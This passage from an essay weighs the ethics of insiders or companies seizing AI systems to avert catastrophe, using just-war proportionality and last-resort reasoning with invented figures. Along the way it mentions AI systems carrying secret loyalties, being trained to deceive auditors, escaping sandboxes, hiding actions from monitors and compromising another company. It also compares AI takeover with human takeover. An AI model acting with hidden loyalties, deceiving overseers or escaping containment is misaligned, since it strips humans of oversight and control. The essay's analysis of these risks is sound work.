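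Davidson also worries about *secret loyalties*, where an AI seems to serve the public but really serves one person, and passes the same loyalty on to the systems it helps build. A company that sincerely meant to give up its power could discover that an employee had arranged to keep that power through a secret loyalty.

A seizure could also make it easier for a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, to take power. In an online discussion of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, one participant argues that plotters would have to trust their AI, because most of the people who could monitor it would oppose the plot. Another expects plotters to deploy their AI without proper safeguards, follow plans they do not fully understand, and train the AI to deceive auditors.

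### War started by frightened states

Other states might go to war to prevent or reverse a seizure. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that AI could give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. They think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a rival government might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it believed that the advantage was coming and that America would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Researchers disagree greatly about how likely this is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

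As under mutual sabotage, a company could provoke such an attack even if its government had no part in the seizure. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program played Go better than any human, as an extension of American state power. The American government has also awarded military contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these companies disabled a foreign state's AI project, that state would have little reason to believe the American government was uninvolved and little time to investigate.

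Patell and Guest ask how America could reassure its rivals that it would not abuse such power. It could make a public promise, so that breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a decisive advantage might be worth far more than a reputation. Even a sincere promise may not last, because intentions can change when new people take office or when power grows. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure what America can do or wants to do, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. A company that had just disabled foreign projects would have removed much of that doubt by showing that it could use AI against other states and was willing to break the law to do so. Its promise to go no further would then be hard to believe.

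Defenders of a seizure could answer that any state that starts a war is responsible for it. Hurka accepts that other people's choices may sometimes reduce an attacker's responsibility. If civilians volunteer to stand around a military target, their deaths arguably count less against attacking it. But he finds it very hard to accept that the other side's wrongdoing removes an attacker's responsibility altogether. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for war, but most people think fighting would have been horribly wrong because it would have risked a global nuclear war.

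Hurka considers several positions between the extremes without choosing one. Under one, an attacker can discount harm if someone else's choice only increases the amount of harm the attack does, as when a government fails to repair bombed waterworks. The attacker cannot discount a nuclear war that the enemy starts in response, because that is a new source of harm. Even under this fairly lenient position, those who seize AI would have to count all the harm from a war that the seizure provoked. The state that attacked in response to the seizure might not be doing wrong if it reasonably believed that the company was about to dominate it.

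The risk of escalation can limit what people may do even for an excellent cause. McMahan's clear example of a disproportionate war is a defensive war that would probably turn nuclear and kill millions or billions of people in neutral countries. He argues in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* that the same danger may make it wrong for Ukraine to pursue all of its just goals. If an invaded country may have to accept less than justice to avoid a nuclear war, a company that claims to be protecting the world must take that risk at least as seriously.

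### The rival shutdown in figures

In the earlier invented example, a rival shutdown had a 14 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe that was otherwise coming. Because the company returned its power only half the time, it also had a 7 per cent chance of ending the danger and then keeping power for good. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody acts. The shutdown then reduces that risk by

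0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

This gain must be weighed against the 7 per cent chance of lasting unaccountable rule, which exists whether or not a catastrophe was coming. If such rule is 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe, its expected harm is 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.028, which cancels the gain. If it is any worse, the shutdown does more harm than good, even without counting the harm from failed attempts.

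If lasting rule is only 20 per cent as bad as the catastrophe, it reduces the gain by 1.4 points, to 1.4. But the attempt fails 86 per cent of the time, and a failure could start a war or leave a misaligned AI running on other people's computers. If failure raised the risk of catastrophe by about 1.6 points, to 21.6 per cent, that would cancel the remaining gain, since 0.86 × 1.6 is about 1.4.

One kind of failure could do this by itself. In 6 per cent of attempts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3), the company gains control and stops its rivals, but its AI does not do what the company intends. If a quarter of these ended in a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

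The 40 per cent threshold does not depend on the shutdown's chance of working. That chance multiplies both the gain and the cost of lasting rule, so it cancels out and leaves

risk of catastrophe ÷ chance that a successful company keeps power = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

A company that doubles its chance of ending the danger also doubles its chance of ruling for good. A better plan therefore does not change the threshold, but a higher risk of catastrophe or a better guarantee that the company will give up its power does. The table shows how the result changes with the risk:

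| Risk if nobody acts | Reduction in risk | How bad lasting rule must be to cancel it | Extra risk per failure that cancels the rest, if lasting rule is 20% as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 20% as bad as the catastrophe | Nothing is left to cancel |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 40% as bad | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 7 points | Just as bad | 6.5 points |
| 90% | 12.6 points | 1.8 times as bad | Impossible: it would take 13 points, and only 10 are left |

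These figures favour the company in several ways. They give the same weight to harm it causes as to harm it fails to prevent. If harm it causes counts double, the threshold at a 20 per cent risk falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If a quarter of the danger comes from the company's own project, which it could stop, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. With the earlier figures for a company that may have a decisive lead, it falls to about 26 per cent, because such a company is more likely to keep its power. Breaking even is also not enough for wide proportionality, which requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done.

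### Rule by a person and rule by an AI

How lasting human rule compares with the catastrophe depends partly on what the catastrophe is. Almost any ruler seems better than extinction, but the comparison is less obvious if the catastrophe is an AI takeover.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who study the question have usually thought an AI takeover would be much worse than a human one. They expected an AI to have completely alien values and do nothing worthwhile with the future, even if it left humans alive. They thought a human ruler, even a selfish one, could use only so much himself and might do something good with the rest.

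Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than societies monitor people. He thought the systems of early 2025 were already much nicer than most people. Someone who seized the world would also probably be worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI seems less likely to be. A human ruler could also make terrible mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid.

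Davidson himself gives several of the best arguments against this view. If an AI has seized power, its makers have failed to control it and may also have failed to give it good values. Future AI systems might also vary far more in their values than humans do. Developers will probably train them mostly on tasks that computers mark automatically, which reward efficiency rather than kindness, and a system driven by efficiency might fill the future with things that are worthless to people. A human ruler, on the other hand, could take an AI's advice, and might treat people better once nobody could threaten him. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that he and others had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

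Davidson's argument from the niceness of AI systems looks weaker now than in early 2025, given Yudkowsky's more recent account of systems that cheat and hide the evidence. Davidson's point about the kind of person who seizes power is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how AI develops. People who seized AI to prevent a catastrophe might be exceptions, but outsiders couldn't reliably tell. But Davidson mostly compares how well human and AI rulers would use the long future, and gives little attention to whether people alive today would survive, which matters a great deal to them. If he is right that human takeover is worse, the rival shutdown in the example would be disproportionate at any risk of AI takeover up to 50 per cent.

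One participant in the discussion of Forethought's report assumes the opposite and concludes that human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover and prevents it. With the invented figures, lasting rule would subtract 0.7 of a point from the gain, leaving 2.1 points.

The most interesting reply is that a human takeover would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If an AI seizes power for a company and then obediently hands it over, alignment efforts have probably succeeded, so an AI takeover was never very likely. Davidson similarly expects that if one company's AI is misaligned, other companies' AIs probably are too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent overall, but only 5 per cent if the company's own AI is obedient. The shutdown then reduces the risk by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 of a percentage point, which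 equals the loss from lasting rule.

Another participant doubts that an AI's obedience would be such good evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system might let a human leader believe he was in charge for as long as he was useful to it. But in that case the human takeover would only have delayed the AI takeover, which is not a reason to seize the AI.

### If extinction seems to outweigh everything

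Supporters of a seizure can object that because extinction is so bad, any seizure with a real chance of preventing it must be proportionate. Reducing the risk by 2.8 percentage points saves 224 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive now. If the shutdown were certain to kill 100,000 bystanders, and each death counted a hundred times, the weighted harm would be equivalent to 10 million deaths, still far less than the benefit. Counting future generations strengthens the case further, even without the view that a catastrophe suspends ordinary moral constraints.

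This comparison sets a permanent loss against a temporary one, but a seizure could also cause permanent losses. The company might never give up power, or its AI might escape its control and cause the extinction that the seizure was supposed to prevent. Counting future generations makes extinction worse, but it also makes lasting tyranny worse, because they would be born under it, so it does not settle which harm is greater.

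The badness of extinction also has to be multiplied by the change in risk, not by the whole risk. People terrified by a 20 per cent chance of extinction can easily assume that a seizure would remove all of it, when in the example it removes about a seventh. If an attempt instead raises the risk by one percentage point, the expected loss is 80 million lives. The greater the stakes, the more it matters whether a seizure would reduce the risk at all, but high stakes are not evidence that it would.

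Enormous stakes also do not justify a plan with only a tiny chance of working. As with the earlier one-in-a-million plan, nobody could tell whether it was more likely to prevent the catastrophe or cause it.

None of these replies works in every case. The warning about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to a reduction of 2.8 points, if good evidence supports that figure. Governments rightly spend a great deal to reduce much smaller risks of much smaller disasters.

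The appeal to permanent losses depends on how bad lasting human rule would be. Someone who cares mainly that humanity survives may think tyranny only 1 per cent as bad as extinction, since people can love their children and enjoy music under a tyrant. Lasting rule would then count for just 0.07 of a point. The appeal is also a weak objection to a staff seizure in which insiders switch off a single system and give it to a regulator the same day, because nobody gains lasting power. Such a seizure could well be proportionate if the system was likely to kill people.

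The change in risk matters less when catastrophe is already nearly certain, because a failed attempt can then raise the risk only slightly. At a 90 per cent risk, the shutdown would still do slightly more good than harm even if every failed attempt made catastrophe certain, provided that lasting rule was only 20 per cent as bad as catastrophe. A group that believes catastrophe is almost inevitable will therefore find nearly any seizure proportionate by its own figures. At a 10 per cent risk, roughly what many experts estimate for extinction, the same shutdown would gain nothing even if failed attempts did no harm.

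## Last resort

In the hypothetical case, shutting down the rival did slightly more good than harm if the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent and failed attempts did little damage. Even if that made the shutdown proportionate, another option might achieve as much with less harm. The last resort condition therefore requires comparing force with other means to the same end, which can include negotiation or retreat, as McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense*.

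An act can pass either the necessity test or the proportionality test and fail the other. In McMahan's example, killing someone is the only way to avoid his vicious pinch, but it is disproportionate, so the victim has to put up with the pinch. Breaking down a neighbour's door to put out a fire is proportionate, but unnecessary if he is at home and would open it. When force is proportionate but unnecessary, there must be another way to avoid the harm. Anyone who tells a frightened engineer that a seizure is not a last resort therefore owes her an explanation of what would work better.

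### Why it does not mean trying everything first

Taken literally, "last resort" means that people must try every peaceful option before they use force. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, calls this the strict version and quotes Walzer's objection that "we can never reach lastness", because there is always something else to try. Trying some options also wastes time, and people die in the meantime. Aloyo's example is sanctions against President Assad, which were unlikely to end the atrocities in Syria in the short or medium term.

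A milder version requires people to try only the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of success, and to give them a reasonable time to work. Aloyo thinks this is still wrong, because peaceful options can kill more people than force does. Suppose negotiations could have ended the Rwandan genocide in two weeks, but armed intervention would have killed only half as many people as would have died during the talks. The milder version would still have required negotiating first. The sanctions against Iraq in the 1990s are a real example of a peaceful measure that may have killed a great many people, including many children.

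The version of last resort that Aloyo finds most plausible ranks options by how awful they are, whether or not they are violent. John Lango, who defends it, would allow force only on "clear and convincing evidence" that each alternative would fail, be disproportionate or be substantially more awful. Aloyo accepts the comparison but thinks it makes last resort redundant, because Hurka's account of proportionality already requires choosing the least harmful of the acceptable options.

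Dropping the last resort condition on these grounds would change little, because the same comparison would still be needed under another name. Keeping the two separate is useful in practice, because people who have worked out that a seizure is better than doing nothing may think they have finished before they have compared it with the other options.

Aloyo's point about violence is more useful. A seizure could be bloodless and still do more harm than a strike or a police raid on a data centre. A lawful measure can also do harm. If a ban on training large models delayed a cure, some patients would die whom the cure would have saved.

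### Lazar on comparing risks

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, works out how to compare options that are not equally likely to succeed. A defender can shoot his attacker dead, which has a 0.9 chance of saving him, or disarm her and break her rib, which has a 0.5 chance. If he must choose the least harmful option that might work, he has to disarm her even if the chance is only 0.1, so that rule ignores his interests. But if he may always choose the option with the best chance, he may kill her even when disarming her has a 0.85 chance and killing her adds only 0.05.

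Lazar finds that cases like these arise for any fixed threshold, so he instead compares the options in pairs and asks whether the extra harm one risks is justified by the extra harm it is likely to prevent. He weights the harms, so that a bystander's broken arm counts for more than the attacker's. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units than the first to avert only four more.

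The defender makes this comparison using the evidence available to him. If he shoots an attacker because he does not know about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them, the shooting can still count as necessary. Lazar does not settle when evidence counts as available, which matters for insiders planning a seizure. They may not know that a regulator is about to act, but unlike the defender, they could have asked. The secrecy that stops them from asking is a poor excuse for not knowing.

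Lazar's condition also allows more than one option, so a defender who is reluctant to do harm may choose a milder one that is less likely to save him. Even if a group correctly judged a seizure to be necessary, this condition alone would not oblige the group to carry it out.

### A lawful option in figures

In the invented example, the rival shutdown gained 1.4 percentage points after subtracting the harm of lasting rule. Suppose that a lawful option, such as a treaty or a regulator's order, has a 10 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and does no serious harm itself. At the same 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, this option gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2.0 percentage points.

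| Option | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Reduction in risk | Cost of lasting rule | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival shutdown | 14% | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Lawful option | 10% | 2.0 points | None | 2.0 points |

The shutdown is more likely than the lawful option to prevent the catastrophe, but it is unnecessary in Lazar's sense because it inflicts 1.4 points more harm to avert 0.8 points more. The two would be equally good if the lawful option had a 7 per cent chance, since 0.2 × 0.07 is 1.4 points.

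That threshold depends on the other assumptions. If each failed shutdown raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 of a point, the shutdown's gain would fall to about 0.7, and a lawful option with a chance of about 3.6 per cent would match it. But someone who thinks lasting rule is only 1 per cent as bad as the catastrophe would put the threshold at nearly 14 per cent.

### The lawful options at the end of 2026

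OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

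These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop voluntarily. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to start again, it acted only after something had gone wrong, and the September pause lasted less than a month. A pause by one company also doesn't stop the others. Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026, but in February it had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. A company that may pause when it sees fit gives competitors much less reason to slow down than one that has promised to pause.

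Many people inside the companies want someone else to impose restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that week and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. An insider who fears a catastrophe can therefore say so openly, and may find senior colleagues who agree. Public appeals such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter can make it easier for companies to slow down together, but they are not binding.

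Outside evaluators have found problems that a company had missed. METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for safety, reported in October that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. Most warnings achieve less than this review did, but evaluators who depend on a company for access can't order it to stop.

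Legislators could give them that power, and some companies seem to be trying to prevent it. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, the lobbying is discouraging, but it also suggests the company expects such laws to matter. The European Union's AI Act already places legal duties on developers of the most capable models. But a duty to test a model or report an accident is much weaker than a duty to stop training it, and OpenAI's pauses were voluntary.

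The American government has been the hardest to move. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. American and Chinese officials talk about AI, but talks alone don't limit anyone's training. An agreement that each side could verify would answer Bessent's argument. It might also provide for joint enforcement against other states, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

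None of this comes close to preventing a catastrophe, and much of it depends on the goodwill of companies that are racing each other. Nor does it show that the lawful options have a 10 per cent chance of success, or even 7. But unlike the rival shutdown, each of them has at least some record. A group that puts the lawful options below 7 per cent and its own plan at 14 is rating the option it knows least about as the more likely to succeed.

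### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared the success rates of violent and nonviolent campaigns for large political change. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a discernible effect and its stated goal came about within two years of its end. By this measure, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 26 per cent of the violent ones.

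They attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people will join a strike or a boycott than an armed group, and a government that shoots unarmed protesters may lose support at home and abroad. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. They also argue that nonviolent methods make security forces more likely to change sides, but they found no significant effect in their own test.

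Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found similar overall success rates of 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. Since 2010, however, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent.

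Critics doubt that the comparison is sound. The sources may not record a nonviolent movement that the police crush in its first week, but they will record a failed rebellion with thousands of dead. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this problem and asked experts to look for missing failures. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) tested how much it matters by re-running the eight main statistical models in their later book. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. In simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. One scholar had already listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

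*Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin 2020) added omitted cases and campaigns from the nineteenth century, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 per cent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) argues that the book misreported some results in its own favour and that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. It adds that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. These criticisms weaken the book's original claim, but the safest conclusion is still that force has no proven advantage.

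The research contains little direct evidence on a seizure by a few people. The violent campaigns in the data are mostly insurgencies with many fighters, and a secret group that took over a computer system would resemble neither them nor a mass protest. The campaigns also aimed to make governments fall or leave, and success is easier to recognise in those cases than when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. The figures cannot be compared with the success rate of coups either, because Powell and Thyne counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for only seven days.

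The explanation may carry over. If numbers help a campaign succeed, a walkout by most of a laboratory's researchers would have that advantage and a seizure would not. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much a company can depend on people who can leave together. That dependence will weaken as AI does more of the research, so staff who hope to use it have a reason to act early.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

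Lawful options may also be weak partly because of what developers intend. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that the usual case for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that one AI team has to do everything itself. He accepts that highly capable AI could cause human extinction and that other projects, if nobody stops them, will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first team to build a safe one should therefore attack the others. Long before the team could do so, it would probably have developed capabilities that surprised people. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could help to regulate the technology.

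He also predicts that the plan would do harm even if nobody carried it out. The team would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. Its members would suspect one another of wanting to back out. If they gained the power they had planned for, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Employees who left would tell others about the plan. Rival developers would then fear for their property, and perhaps for their safety, and would race harder and take less care.

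A plan to use force can spoil the alternatives to it, which affects whether force is a last resort. Suppose a company secretly prepares to disable its rivals, the plan leaks, and the rivals refuse to negotiate a joint pause. The company can't then cite their refusal as proof that negotiation was hopeless, because it is partly to blame for the refusal.

Critch does not reject force altogether. He thinks humanity should have some way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build that capability.

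He offers no data to support his warnings about what such a plan would do to a team. His claim that demonstrations persuade outsiders is easier to check, and events in 2026 give it mixed support. By September, OpenAI had unveiled systems so capable that its leaders spoke of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and its agents had broken out of a test and compromised another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused because of the incident, but Bessent still ruled out a national pause.

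### Whether the window is closing

The best reply to Critch's essay came from its readers. One wrote that most people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which they see the danger and other institutions do not. Telling them that the problem belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. They may agree that a pivotal act would probably fail but think regulation is even less likely to work. On this account, they disagree with Critch because they are more pessimistic about institutions, not because they have made a mistake in logic, as he supposes.

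The reply is stronger if time is short. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and by then a dangerous system may be running or the people who could have stopped it may have lost their access. Waiting can also make a threat harder to stop, as it did with Germany in the 1930s.

But a group can often try a lawful option first and keep a seizure in reserve. Suppose that the lawful option has only a 5 per cent chance, so that by itself it gains 1.0 point and loses to the seizure's 1.4. If it fails, the group can still seize control, provided that this is still possible and would work as well as before. The gain from trying the lawful option first is

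1.0 + 0.95 × (chance that a seizure is still possible) × 1.4

This is more than 1.4 whenever that chance is above about 30 per cent. Weak lawful options alone therefore do not justify acting now. The group would also have to be about 70 per cent sure that it would lose the opportunity by waiting.

The result assumes that a failed seizure would ruin the lawful option, perhaps because governments would stop listening to anyone who warned of the danger. If the lawful option survived undamaged, the 30 per cent would rise to about 95, and acting first would look much better. A failed seizure might even frighten legislators into passing the law, but it might also start a war, which the calculation leaves out.

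Waiting can also improve the lawful options. Another reader of the essay observed that a shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser, and people who have prepared detailed proposals can then get them approved quickly. A third reader suggested that a safe project in the lead could use its AI to strengthen everybody's defences and help rivals reach agreements, without attacking anyone. He conceded that less careful projects might overtake it in the meantime.

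Several kinds of evidence would support the claim that the window is closing:

- *AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.* OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which is a step in this direction.
- *Developers can no longer contain or recall their systems.* OpenAI contained the model that reached the internet in September, though it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has warned of agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. A group of such agents that nobody could shut down would be much stronger evidence.
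- *Officials who have seen the evidence refuse to act, or lose the power to.* Bessent's refusal counts here, but he speaks for one government, and he might answer differently if China agreed to stop.
- *Companies shut out the people who check on them.* In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research were still able to publish what they had found.

A group should also say in advance what would show that there is still time, because otherwise it can read every new model as a sign that time has run out. It would need to distinguish how long the world has to prevent a catastrophe from how long the group has to take control. Insiders who are about to lose their passwords have less time to seize the AI, but a regulator may have as much time to act as before.

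Evidence good enough to justify a seizure is usually good enough to show to a regulator or a court first. If the danger is too sudden for that, insiders might still be able to stop the one system in front of them, but a company would hardly have time to prepare to shut down every rival in the world.
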